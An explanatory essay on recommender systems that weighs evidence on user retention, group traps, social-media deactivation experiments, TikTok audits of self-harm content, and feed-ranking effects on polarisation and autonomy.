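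## Whether staying shows satisfaction, and when keeping users is wrong

Return visits are in some ways better evidence of value than engagement. A user deciding whether to watch one more video already has it playing in front of her, but when she decides the next day whether to open the app, nothing is playing and she remembers how the last session left her feeling. Kleinberg and colleagues assign this second decision to the reflective self. A subscriber also has to keep paying, so one who stays for two years has passed up 24 monthly chances to spend the money on something else.

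In long experiments at YouTube and Facebook, low-quality content increased use only for a while, which fits this argument. Low churn is therefore some evidence that a recommender serves people well, but the strength of that evidence depends on why they come back.

### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a way to estimate value from return visits. The researchers, all at Meta, accept that some visits are impulsive, as when someone picks up her phone to check for notifications. They try to separate impulse from value by how long the effect of a session lasts. In their model, the rate at which a user opens the app at time *t* is

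$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ a_{t'}\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + b_{t'}\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right]$$

Here μ is her base rate, and the sum is over her past sessions. On average, a session at time *t′* directly triggers *a* extra visits through impulse and *b* through its usefulness to her, which the paper calls utility. The two β values set how quickly these effects fade, and impulse is assumed to fade faster.

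In the simulations, the effect of a session on later visits decayed at a rate of 4 for moreish sessions (β₁) and 1 for useful ones (β₂). Suppose time is measured in days, and that 100 purely moreish sessions and 100 purely useful ones each trigger 40 extra visits in total. After the moreish sessions, 39 of the 40 visits come within a day. After the useful ones, 25 come within a day and 15 come later, so late returns are the sign that users found value.

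How strongly a session triggers return visits depends on what the user saw. The model represents the user with two lists of numbers, one for what tempts her and one for what is useful to her, and takes the dot product of each with the items' own numbers. A program fits both lists to the times she returned, and the service then ranks items by the usefulness list alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both lists if their assumptions hold. Several of these assumptions are strong. One user's visits must not affect another's, although on a social network a friend's comment is a common reason to return. What the app shows a user must not depend on when she visited before, although recommenders learn from every visit. The model also leaves out long-term addiction. If moreish videos gradually build a habit of opening the app every morning, the method would count that lasting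 effect as utility.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated visits generated from the same model. Ranking by the estimated utility list gave the simulated user as much utility as the setup allowed. Ranking by a mixture of both lists, their stand-in for engagement, gave about half as much, even when her impulses and goals conflicted only slightly. The method therefore works if people behave as the model assumes, but these tests don't show whether they do. When impulse and utility faded equally fast, the program could not distinguish them. That test used about a million sessions for one user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many, so a real service would have to pool data from similar people, as the researchers suggest.

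They also warn that a company could use the same model to maximise daily active users by making each session moreish enough to trigger the next. Return visits would then stop being good evidence of value, because the company could increase them without making the service more valuable to users.

In a survey by Bakhshi and colleagues, whether people found a video worthwhile was a poor predictor of whether they returned the next day. This gives less support to the idea that people return to what they value. But the result concerns one video and a return the next day, while the argument for retention is about use over months.

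### Staying because others stay

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use social media partly because everyone around them does. Their main samples, from the summer of 2023, included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users at US colleges. They first measured the smallest payment each student would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. A computer would later draw an offer, and a selected student would receive it only if it was at least as high as the sum she had settled on, so holding out for more than she needed could only lose her an offer she would have been willing to accept.

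The students then faced the same choice, this time assuming that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, they said how much it would be worth to them to have all the participating students, including themselves, deactivate.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivating alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
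| Deactivating after others were asked to | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| All participating students deactivating | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By these averages, a TikTok user is $24 worse off than she would be if the whole group stopped using it, but leaving on her own would make her another $55 worse off. She therefore stays and counts as a retained user. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

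About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for the group to stop using the platform, but many others were content for it to continue, so not everyone was in the trap. The averages may also be too negative, because people who disliked the platforms may have been more likely to take part. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to do so. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

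The group deactivation was also only a possibility, because Bursztyn and colleagues told students that it would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university joined. Participants put the chance of the Instagram deactivation at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were keener on it. The researchers would pay the other students if it happened, so some participants may have seen it as a favour to their friends. But the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, and users still wanted a substantial payment for everyone to give up those apps.

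*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up brief, reports that only 33% of the TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than would have paid for the four-week break. A month off with one's friends may appeal to people who don't want TikTok to disappear. Among users who did want their platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises group breaks from social media, so they have a financial interest in the idea.

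### Experiments that paid people to leave

If people stay because a service is good for them, leaving should make them feel worse. Allcott, Braghieri and Eichmeyer tested this before the 2018 US midterm elections by having people deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher wellbeing.

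People who had spent a month away from Facebook continued to use it less afterwards, and they valued it less. If they had decided afresh each day that Facebook was worth visiting, the break should have made little difference later. The lasting drop suggests that some earlier use was habit, or that people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook.

Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report two larger experiments from the weeks before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. According to Business Today (2026), participants received $150 for deactivating their accounts for six weeks, while the comparison group received $25 for deactivating for only the first week. Having both groups deactivate for the first week helped rule out effects of the deactivation process itself, according to Northeastern University.

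People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the comparison group on a combined index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and people who left Instagram improved by 0.041. An improvement of 0.06 would move the median person past about 2% of other people. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Participants rated their own moods, and the weeks before an election may be an unusually good time to avoid political arguments. The researchers ran the study in partnership with Meta.

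PsyPost, however, describes a review that pooled past studies of giving up social media and found no statistically significant effect on positive moods, negative moods or life satisfaction. A pooled estimate could easily miss an effect as small as 0.06. Most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe. By December 2025, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues had run pilots with 894 people in three countries and were planning a much wider experiment (*Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, 2025).

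Leaving seems to do little harm to people's happiness, yet the students wanted around $50 to do so. One explanation is that people overestimate what they will miss, and Bursztyn and colleagues accept that the fear of exclusion could rest partly on such misjudgements. Another is that people care about more than their mood. Someone might feel calmer without Instagram and still mind that she didn't hear about a friend's party.

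### The price of leaving for good

People in these experiments could go back. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that their content and contacts would be unchanged, so the $55 and $47 don't include the cost of losing them. A photographer who leaves Instagram permanently may lose ten years of pictures and the followers who bring her work. Economists call such losses switching costs when a customer would incur them by moving to a rival service. If a rival were worth $3 a month more to her but moving cost her $60, she would need 20 months to recover the cost, so she may well stay even though she thinks the rival is better.

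A recommender also makes it harder to switch services. A rival has no record of a new user's choices, so its first recommendations will probably be worse than those of a service that has recorded them for years. Sometimes there is no rival. If a football club announces its matches only on Facebook, parents will open Facebook every week whatever they think of the feed.

Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a platform can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use it. For example, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads. X has also limited how well its service works with LinkedIn and Instagram. TikTok could raise the students' $55 by making the app more enjoyable or by making life without it worse, and churn would fall either way.

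### Ways of lowering churn

Judging an attempt to lower churn therefore requires knowing how it works. Better recommendations usually give people a good reason to stay. If a film service learns that a subscriber likes slow Japanese dramas and finds her six more, she gets something for her money. But a recommender can also keep people by becoming harder to stop using, and the company may describe both changes as improved relevance. Asking users a few weeks later whether they are glad they spent the time would help distinguish the two changes.

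Suggested breaks can benefit both the user and the platform. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a user whose interest falls with heavy use and recovers while she is away. If the app keeps recommending content without a break, her visits eventually collapse, so a well-timed break can increase use over the long run. The method did better than short-sighted alternatives on simulated behaviour built from two real datasets. Its goal is still to increase the number of interactions, though, so it would suggest a break when her interest was running out, but not when she was enjoying herself late at night before an exam.

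A reminder that a user asked for, such as an alert about a new season of her favourite series, helps her do what she already wanted. A notification that the app sends because a model predicts she is about to leave is harder to defend. It may truthfully tell her that her cousin posted a photo, but the cousin also posted last week, when the user was visiting daily, and the app didn't mention it. The company timed the message to avoid losing her, and it may work because she is worried about being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators could change the default number and type of notifications, so that people who want more have to opt in.

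Obstacles to cancelling make leaving harder without improving the service. If a confusing form stops one in five subscribers who try to cancel, churn falls by a fifth, just as it would if better recommendations had persuaded them to stay. Some obstacles are justified. A confirmation step keeps people from deleting ten years of photos by accident, and a discount offered to people who are leaving benefits them if they can decline it with one click. But requiring people to cancel by phone during office hours, when they can join online in a minute, protects only the company's revenue.

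### A language app that nags

A language app that sends a reminder every evening and counts consecutive days of practice pressures a user to stay, though she did sign up to learn Spanish. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites Luis von Ahn, the creator of Duolingo, who argues that learning has to become as addictive as social media to compete with the other apps on a phone. He acknowledges a trade-off between how much Duolingo teaches and how well it retains people.

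Anwar and colleagues offer a way to think about this trade-off. In their model, each option has an enrichment value, which is what the person really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose she weights them equally:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lesson | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
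| Lesson with streaks and reminders | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Scrolling through a feed | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Revising for an exam | 8 | 2 | 5 |

If the user would otherwise scroll, she chooses the feed over the plain lesson, but she chooses the nagging version over the feed, which raises her enrichment from 1 to 5. If she would otherwise revise, she still revises when offered the plain lesson, but the nagging version draws her away and lowers her enrichment from 8 to 5. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a service should sometimes help a user stay away by showing her only the least tempting items or nothing at all.

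A language app counts a learner as retained if she taps through one easy exercise at 11:55 pm to save her streak, even though she has hardly learned anything. Its log looks the same whether she is learning or only keeping her streak. The company could check whether the reminders help people learn by giving a Spanish test to users with and without them. The proof of which recommendations are best applies only to a service that knows how enriching and tempting each alternative is, and real services know little about that. A learner knows more about her own alternatives, so letting her choose the hours for reminders, or turn them off without losing her record, would deal with much of the problem.

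### A feed that saves its best videos

Suppose a video app has ten excellent videos for a user and plenty of dull ones. An evening with an excellent video is worth one unit more to her than whatever else she would have done, and an evening with a dull one is worth one unit less. She leaves for good after three dull evenings in a row.

If the app shows the excellent videos first, she has ten good evenings and three dull ones, and leaves after 13 evenings with a gain of 7. If it holds back each excellent video until she is one dull evening from leaving, she gets one every third evening. She then stays for 33 evenings and sees the same ten excellent videos, but ends up with a loss of 13.

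This can happen without anyone planning it. Very active users come back whatever they see, so a system trained on return visits could learn that a great video has the most effect on someone who has started visiting less often. The engineers might see only that retention had gone up.

It is wrong to use the good videos to keep her through evenings that she would be better off spending elsewhere. A defender could say that every service has to put its videos in some order, and that television has always spread its best programmes over the week. That is a fair reply if the other evenings are at least as good as her alternatives, because the delay then leaves her no worse off. The tactic also depends on her not knowing about it, since a user who understood the rule could get better videos by pretending to lose interest.

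### When good service ends in churn

Some services succeed when their users no longer need them. Suppose 4% of a dating app's users leave each month because they have found a partner, and another 4% leave in frustration. Churn is 8%, and the average stay is 12.5 months. The company then improves its matching, so that 8% leave each month because they have found a partner and only 2% leave in frustration. Churn rises to 10% and the average stay falls to 10 months, although the share of leavers who found a partner has risen from half to four in five. The new version would fail a launch test based on retention.

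Agarwal and colleagues' proposed method has the same flaw. It treats a session as useful if it leads to a lasting rise in visits, so the session in which someone met her future husband on a dating site would look worthless if she then stopped visiting. The same problem arises when a student finishes a course or an applicant on a job site is hired.

These companies do have some reason to let people go, because a happy couple may recommend a dating app to single friends. The incentive also depends on how a company charges. A school that bills by the month loses revenue when a student finishes early, while one that sells the whole course for a single price loses no revenue. However it charges, a company can count a finished course as a success and ask people who close their accounts why they are leaving. A dating app that recorded "met someone" separately from "gave up" could train its recommender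 to increase the number of people who leave because they met someone.

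## What harms have been shown

People can keep using a service that does them little good without coming to any harm. The accusation that recommender systems do cause harm usually combines four claims. Suppose a 14-year-old who worries about her weight keeps seeing videos that praise extreme thinness. A critic of her feed could mean that:

1. The videos are harmful, in the sense that they could hurt someone like her.
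2. The ranking shows her more of them than she would otherwise see.
3. Seeing them makes her health worse.
4. A different ranking would do her less harm.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The content is harmful | Independent judgements by several people, preferably including clinicians, using written criteria |
| The ranking shows more of it | An audit that compares the feed with another ordering, or compares accounts that behave differently |
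| Exposure causes the harm | An experiment that randomly changes how much of the content people see |
| A different ranking would cause less | An experiment that randomly assigns people to rankings and measures the harm itself |

The fourth claim doesn't follow from the other three. With a different ranking, the girl might search for the videos herself, or the new feed might contain something worse. The fourth claim can also be true when the others are false, because a duller feed might help her by getting her to put the phone down.

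### Lost time and lost sleep

In late 2024 the Harris Institute polled 1,000 people in France aged 13 to 25. More than eight in ten said they spent too much or far too much time on social media, according to Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025).

Ranking accounts for some of that time. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed around the 2020 US election. Cunningham and colleagues report that over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

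It is less clear how much of the lost time people would have regretted. If someone spends an hour a day on Facebook and regrets half of it, a 20% cut removes 12 minutes, but those could be minutes they would have enjoyed. They may also spend that time on another app.

The evidence on sleep is weaker. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) cites research that links addictive use of social media to sleep and attention problems. Poor sleep could also be a cause of heavy use, since people who can't sleep may reach for their phones. An experiment could change how people's feeds are ranked and record when they fall asleep, but the main experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X focused on platform use and political attitudes.

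### Test accounts on TikTok

Most of the evidence on self-harm videos comes from test accounts, which researchers or their programs operate as ordinary users would. In its 2023 study, Amnesty International set up 40 automated TikTok accounts with a registered age of 13, half in the United States and half in Kenya. Each scrolled through the For You feed for just under an hour a day over ten days. Some accounts watched a video twice if its description contained any of 150 terms related to mental health, and skipped everything else. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the study ended, leaving 31 to analyse.

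Reviewers classified 540 of the videos that TikTok recommended to a sample of these accounts. The share they considered potentially harmful rose from 17% in the first hour to 44% in the tenth. This category was broad, including videos of people describing their own depression without romanticising it as well as posts that encouraged suicide. Amnesty chose the broad definition because it was concerned about the cumulative effect of a feed full of such videos, but the 44% therefore doesn't measure how much of the feed promoted self-harm.

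Another group of accounts rewatched both mental-health videos and videos on general topics such as comedy and travel. Mental-health content stayed below 10% of their recommendations throughout. The feed therefore seems to fill with mental-health content when a user shows little interest in anything else, which may describe some depressed teenagers but not most teenagers. Amnesty acknowledged that 40 accounts were too few for statistical tests.

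For the 2025 study, a researcher manually ran three accounts in France, again registered to 13-year-olds, and rewatched any video that was sad or related to mental health. Within 20 minutes, almost every video they were shown was about mental health. Within three hours, all three accounts had been shown videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

Amnesty International copied parts of one account's watch history onto automated accounts and collected the next recommendations. When sad videos that the original account had rewatched made up 4.9% of the copied history, almost 13% of the new recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad. Self-harm videos had a weaker effect. The increase in sad videos is less surprising than it looks, because the original account had skipped videos on other topics, so sad videos made up much more than 4.9% of its viewing time.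 All the histories also came from a single account.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, 2026) varied the behaviour of their test accounts more systematically. They ran 30 new accounts in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day in one of three ways.

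| Behaviour | Share of recommendations about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watched mental-health videos for longer | About 45% |
| Watched every video for about 7 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skipped mental-health videos and watched others for longer | 11–13% |

What the accounts watched affected their recommendations far more than what they had searched for. Among accounts that watched mental-health videos for longer, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos, but they continued to receive harmful ones, including some about suicide. The language model that labelled the videos was only moderately accurate at recognising harmful ones. Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on recommendations, even if the user then avoids the topic. But every account in the study had searched, so there was no comparison with accounts that never had.

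A larger audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), used accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with registered ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. When the accounts searched for harmful terms, between 35% and 56% of the results were harmful, but the level of harmful content in their feeds soon returned to what it had been before the search.

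Saffari and Pierri also recorded what TikTok showed accounts that scrolled past each video within a second, which gave the platform little behaviour to learn from. In France, about 23% of these videos were harmful, whatever the account's age. In Italy, the share rose from 27.9% at age 13 to 48.6% at 19. These figures aren't comparable with Amnesty's because they cover 13 kinds of content, of which sexually suggestive videos were the most common. They also depend on a language model's judgements, whose agreement with those of native speakers scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

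Audits have produced conflicting evidence on whether TikTok protects its youngest users. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an experiment in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds were shown harmful content sooner and more often than older users' accounts. Jamie and colleagues cite another experiment, which found almost the same rates of harmful content for minors and adults. Timing may explain part of the difference, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date.

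Dittmer (2026), who works on the subject for Amnesty, writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that TikTok has repeatedly disputed findings like Amnesty's, pointing to its content rules and user tools. Dittmer adds that in November 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding similar to Amnesty's.

The audits by Amnesty and by Jamie and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that TikTok shows more sad and depressive videos to accounts that linger on them. The audits can't show how these videos affect viewers, because the test accounts did not belong to real users.

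### From exposure to mental health

Most of the evidence that the videos themselves do harm comes from people who have been ill and from their families. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents. 43% said they had received content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle, though they hadn't looked for it, and 59% said TikTok content had lowered their self-esteem. The survey can't show whether the content contributed to their illness or whether TikTok recommended it because they were already ill.

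A student in Manila with bipolar disorder told Amnesty International that his feed kept showing sad content after his mood had improved. His account suggests that a recommender could prolong a bad period by continuing to base recommendations on what the user watched during it.

The best-known case is Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died after harming herself. A coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. She had viewed about 16,000 Instagram posts in her last six months. Roughly 13% of them, or more than eleven a day, concerned suicide, depression or self-harm. At the inquest, a Meta representative said it was important to let people with suicidal thoughts express themselves online. A coroner can examine one life in far more detail than any experiment can, but can't observe what would have happened if the person had seen a different feed.

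Researchers can't ethically show self-harm videos to depressed teenagers, so much of the causal evidence on mental health comes from experiments in which they paid people to leave social media altogether. In the largest of these, six weeks away from Facebook or Instagram improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations at most.

The dispute is partly about how much such a small effect matters. The improvement is arguably trivial for someone who gave up an app for six weeks, but it is an average, which could combine a large benefit for a few people with none for the rest. Participants also left while their friends stayed, so they may have felt left out in a way they wouldn't have if everyone had left together.

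These experiments also removed everything on the platform, including messages from friends, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking. Gauthier and colleagues came closer with an experiment on X, in which people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed reported wellbeing that was 0.03 standard deviations lower after seven weeks. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes an effect as large as the one from leaving Facebook.

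The participants in the Facebook, Instagram and X experiments were adults, with an average age of about 50 on X, so the results are a poor guide to how ranking affects 14-year-olds. Comparing teenagers who use social media a lot with those who use it little can't show whether it makes them unhappy, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones. The claim that ranking harms adolescents' mental health has therefore not been tested directly, and the evidence for it consists of the audits, personal accounts and a small average effect in adults.

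Changes in ranking may affect specific experiences more clearly than general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes can alter how often people say they have experienced harassment, for example, but seldom affect wellbeing or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect.

### Rabbit holes and people's own choices

Later studies, summarised by Milli and colleagues, found that YouTube viewers often reach extreme channels through their own subscriptions and through links on other sites. These findings count against the strong form of the "rabbit hole" theory, which was often applied to politics on YouTube and holds that recommendations lead people step by step to extreme material they would never have looked for. If a man subscribes to an extremist's channel after reading about it on a forum, YouTube may well recommend the next video, but he was already interested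 before it did.

Some researchers have used pairs of automated accounts to separate the recommender's influence from the user's. One account copies a real user's behaviour and the other follows recommendations at random, so a difference between them shows how much the user's own choices matter. Efstratiou and colleagues, who describe this method, also cite an experiment by Twitter and outside academics on about two million users. The experiment found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but it didn't find that ranking amplified extreme groups.

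An analysis of Twitter feeds suggests that people do much of the political sorting themselves. Researchers measured how much participants who saw the same accounts also shared a political side, on a scale where 0 means no sorting. The chronological feed scored 0.15 and the engagement-based feed 0.06.

This evidence has limits. Subscriptions can depend on earlier recommendations, as in the experiment on X, where the algorithmic feed led people to follow more conservative accounts. Subscriptions and outside links also can't explain the results of Amnesty's 2023 audit of TikTok, because the accounts it used followed nobody, searched for nothing and only watched what TikTok recommended. However, the researchers had programmed the accounts to show an interest in mental health, so the audit shows that TikTok's feed intensifies an interest, not that it creates one.

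### The 2020 election experiments

Replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones in 2020 increased one possible harm and reduced another. People saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. They also saw more political posts on both platforms.

Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes after three months. Related experiments that showed people fewer reshared posts, or fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

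These results are evidence against the claim that showing posts in date order would have made individual Facebook and Instagram users less polarised within a few months in 2020. They are now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments tested that year's rankings and Facebook changed how it ranked political posts in 2021.

### Newer experiments on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts make people hostile by changing only those posts in the feed, as described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Switching to a chronological feed is a less precise test because it changes everything else in the feed too. The experiment later appeared in *Science*, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

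Researchers built a browser extension that reordered X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users completed a ten-day experiment with the extension. Their feeds changed only after the third day.

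The researchers randomly divided participants between two trials, each with its own comparison group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Feelings towards the other party afterwards | Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) |
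|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer | 5.1 points lower |
| More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder | 5.1 points higher |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between Americans of different parties. The margins of error are wide, from almost zero to more than four degrees in both trials. Sadness while scrolling also fell in one trial and rose in the other, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

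This is good evidence that hostile posts cause some hostility and that a ranking designed to bury them would reduce it, but it doesn't show that chronological order would do the same. In the 2023 audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, tweets hostile to the other side were only about 27% less common in the chronological timeline than in the engagement-based one, while the browser extension removed 91% of hostile posts from view. If feelings warmed in proportion to the drop in hostile posts, chronological order would warm them by only about 0.6 degrees. This is a rough estimate because the two studies defined hostility differently, but a change that small would be hard to detect.

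A seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. About a quarter of its 4,965 American participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. In this group, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

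Their opinions on policy and current events, taken together, moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Party allegiance and hostility to the other party didn't change. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, pointed out in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that these effects are small by the usual standards but appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. It is unknown whether the effects would keep growing.

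Moving from the algorithmic to the chronological feed didn't shift opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, users who had started on the chronological one had changed whom they followed so much that even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. If something similar had happened on Facebook before 2020, switching off the ranking for three months would not have undone it. However, people who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently from those who don't, which could partly explain the asymmetry.

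The concern is that a company could shift many people's opinions through a ranking they didn't choose and can't inspect. A shift to the right or left isn't a harm in itself.

### What a three-month experiment can miss

Experiments that compare users with different feeds can't detect an effect that reaches both groups equally. If politicians become angrier because angry posts spread further, people with chronological feeds will hear the same speeches as everyone else. Comparing the two groups will then show no difference, even if the whole country has become more hostile.

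Like holdouts, such experiments miss how creators respond. Efstratiou and colleagues compared the feeds of 376 Twitter users, half on the left and half on the right. The chronological feeds contained posts from about 22,900 accounts and the engagement-based feeds from about 11,800. Six of the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feeds belonged to major news organisations, such as the Associated Press and the BBC, but none of the top ten in the engagement-based feeds did.

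A newspaper that loses readers this way may dismiss reporters or write angrier headlines. The Twitter data show which accounts the ranking rewarded in early 2023, but not how creators responded. A 2019 Facebook analysis described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that some do respond. Many of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans had administrators abroad, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia. These administrators mainly copied and reposted material that had high engagement.

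Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a ranking lowers the mental health of 1% of users by half a standard deviation, a substantial drop, and has no effect on anyone else. On a service with a billion users, this would harm ten million people, but the average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations. A simple experiment with two equal groups would need about 1.25 million people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

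If researchers could identify the vulnerable group in advance and recruit only from it, about 130 people would be enough. The experiment would need careful safeguards, but it could reduce people's exposure to harmful videos instead of increasing it. Piccardi and colleagues have shown that a browser extension can do this for political posts without the platform's cooperation. A phone app such as TikTok would be harder to modify from outside.

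### Which harms have the best evidence

The table lists the harms from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Harm | Does ranking increase exposure? | Does exposure cause harm? | Would another ranking help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time people regret | Yes, experiments show that it increases time spent | People say so in surveys | Date order reduces time spent, but its effect on regret is unknown |
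| Hostility and brief anger | Yes, in an audit of Twitter | Yes, by a small amount | Yes, if it buries hostile posts |
| Unchosen influence on political opinions | Yes, on X in 2023 | Opinions shifted, but whether that is a harm is disputed | Switching back didn't reverse the shift |
| Harm from self-harm and body-image content | Yes for depressive content, in audits of TikTok | Individual cases and patients' reports suggest it | Untested |
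| Poorer mental health in general | Unclear | Leaving a platform helps adults slightly | No effect detected, but tests on adolescents are lacking |
| Lost sleep | It increases time spent, but perhaps not at night | Studies show a link, not a cause | Untested |
| Political extremism through rabbit holes | Little evidence beyond people's own choices | Unclear | Unclear |

Ranking the harms by seriousness would change their order. Regretting half an hour on Facebook is trivial compared with a child's death, so it can be reasonable to act on weaker evidence about self-harm videos. A company that stopped recommending videos about suicide methods to 13-year-olds would lose little if the videos turned out to be less dangerous than they seem. The decision is harder for videos of people describing their own depression. Some viewers may feel worse after watching them, while others may learn that they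 are not alone or where to find help.

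## Autonomy, manipulation and addiction

Critics of recommender systems say that feeds undermine people's autonomy, manipulate them or make them addicted. These objections don't depend on anyone's health or mood getting worse. They often appear together, but each can be true without the others.

Autonomy is the capacity to govern one's own life. *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy* (del Valle and Lara, 2023) divides it into competence, which is roughly the ability to make decisions, and authenticity, which is roughly acting on desires that are one's own. Manipulation is a way of influencing someone, and it can happen without addiction, as when a salesman manipulates a customer into a single purchase. Addiction is a pattern in a person's own behaviour, and it can develop without a manipulator, since people can become addicted to things that nobody designed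 for them.

Comparing two hypothetical feeds with the same posts in the same order helps separate the complaints. Nora chose one herself, asking for 30 posts a day about pottery, 20 about her town and 10 about celebrities. A ranking model inferred the other from her clicks and happened to arrive at the same 60 posts. An hour with either feed would be the same for her, so anything wrong with only the inferred feed must lie in how it was produced or in what the model will do next.

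### Wanting to want

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. A willing addict takes the drug just as often but is content to want it. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Someone who recorded only how often these people took the drug couldn't tell them apart.

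In *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023), Krook and Blockx apply this distinction to recommender systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Recommenders rank items by what people do.
2. What people do expresses their first-order desires.
3. People govern themselves only when they act on desires they endorse.
4. So a recommender can steer people while bypassing the part of them that governs.

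Ranking mostly follows behaviour, including that of other users. Even if a user clicked only on posts she endorsed, collaborative filtering would let the impulsive behaviour of similar users affect her feed. But some of the behaviour that platforms count is deliberate, such as following an account or pressing "not interested", and many platforms also use survey answers or quality scores.

The claim that behaviour expresses first-order desires is less accurate. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) imagines someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds only because his spouse is talking to him, so the pause expresses no desire for the video. The log therefore mixes actions that people endorse with ones they regret and ones they never intended. This mixture is enough to support the argument, because a system that can't separate these actions will promote content that leads to any of them.

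The third premise is too strong for small choices. Someone who laughs at a dog video probably has no view on whether she wants to like dog videos, but that doesn't mean she has lost control of her life. Endorsement matters more when a person's desires conflict.

Second-order desires also have causes. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and deeply regrets it because she wants to paint. If she had absorbed her parents' views more thoroughly, she might endorse being a lawyer without reservation. Her desires would then agree, but it would be odd to say she had become more independent of her parents. Endorsing a desire is better evidence of self-government if the person would still endorse it after learning what led her to do so.

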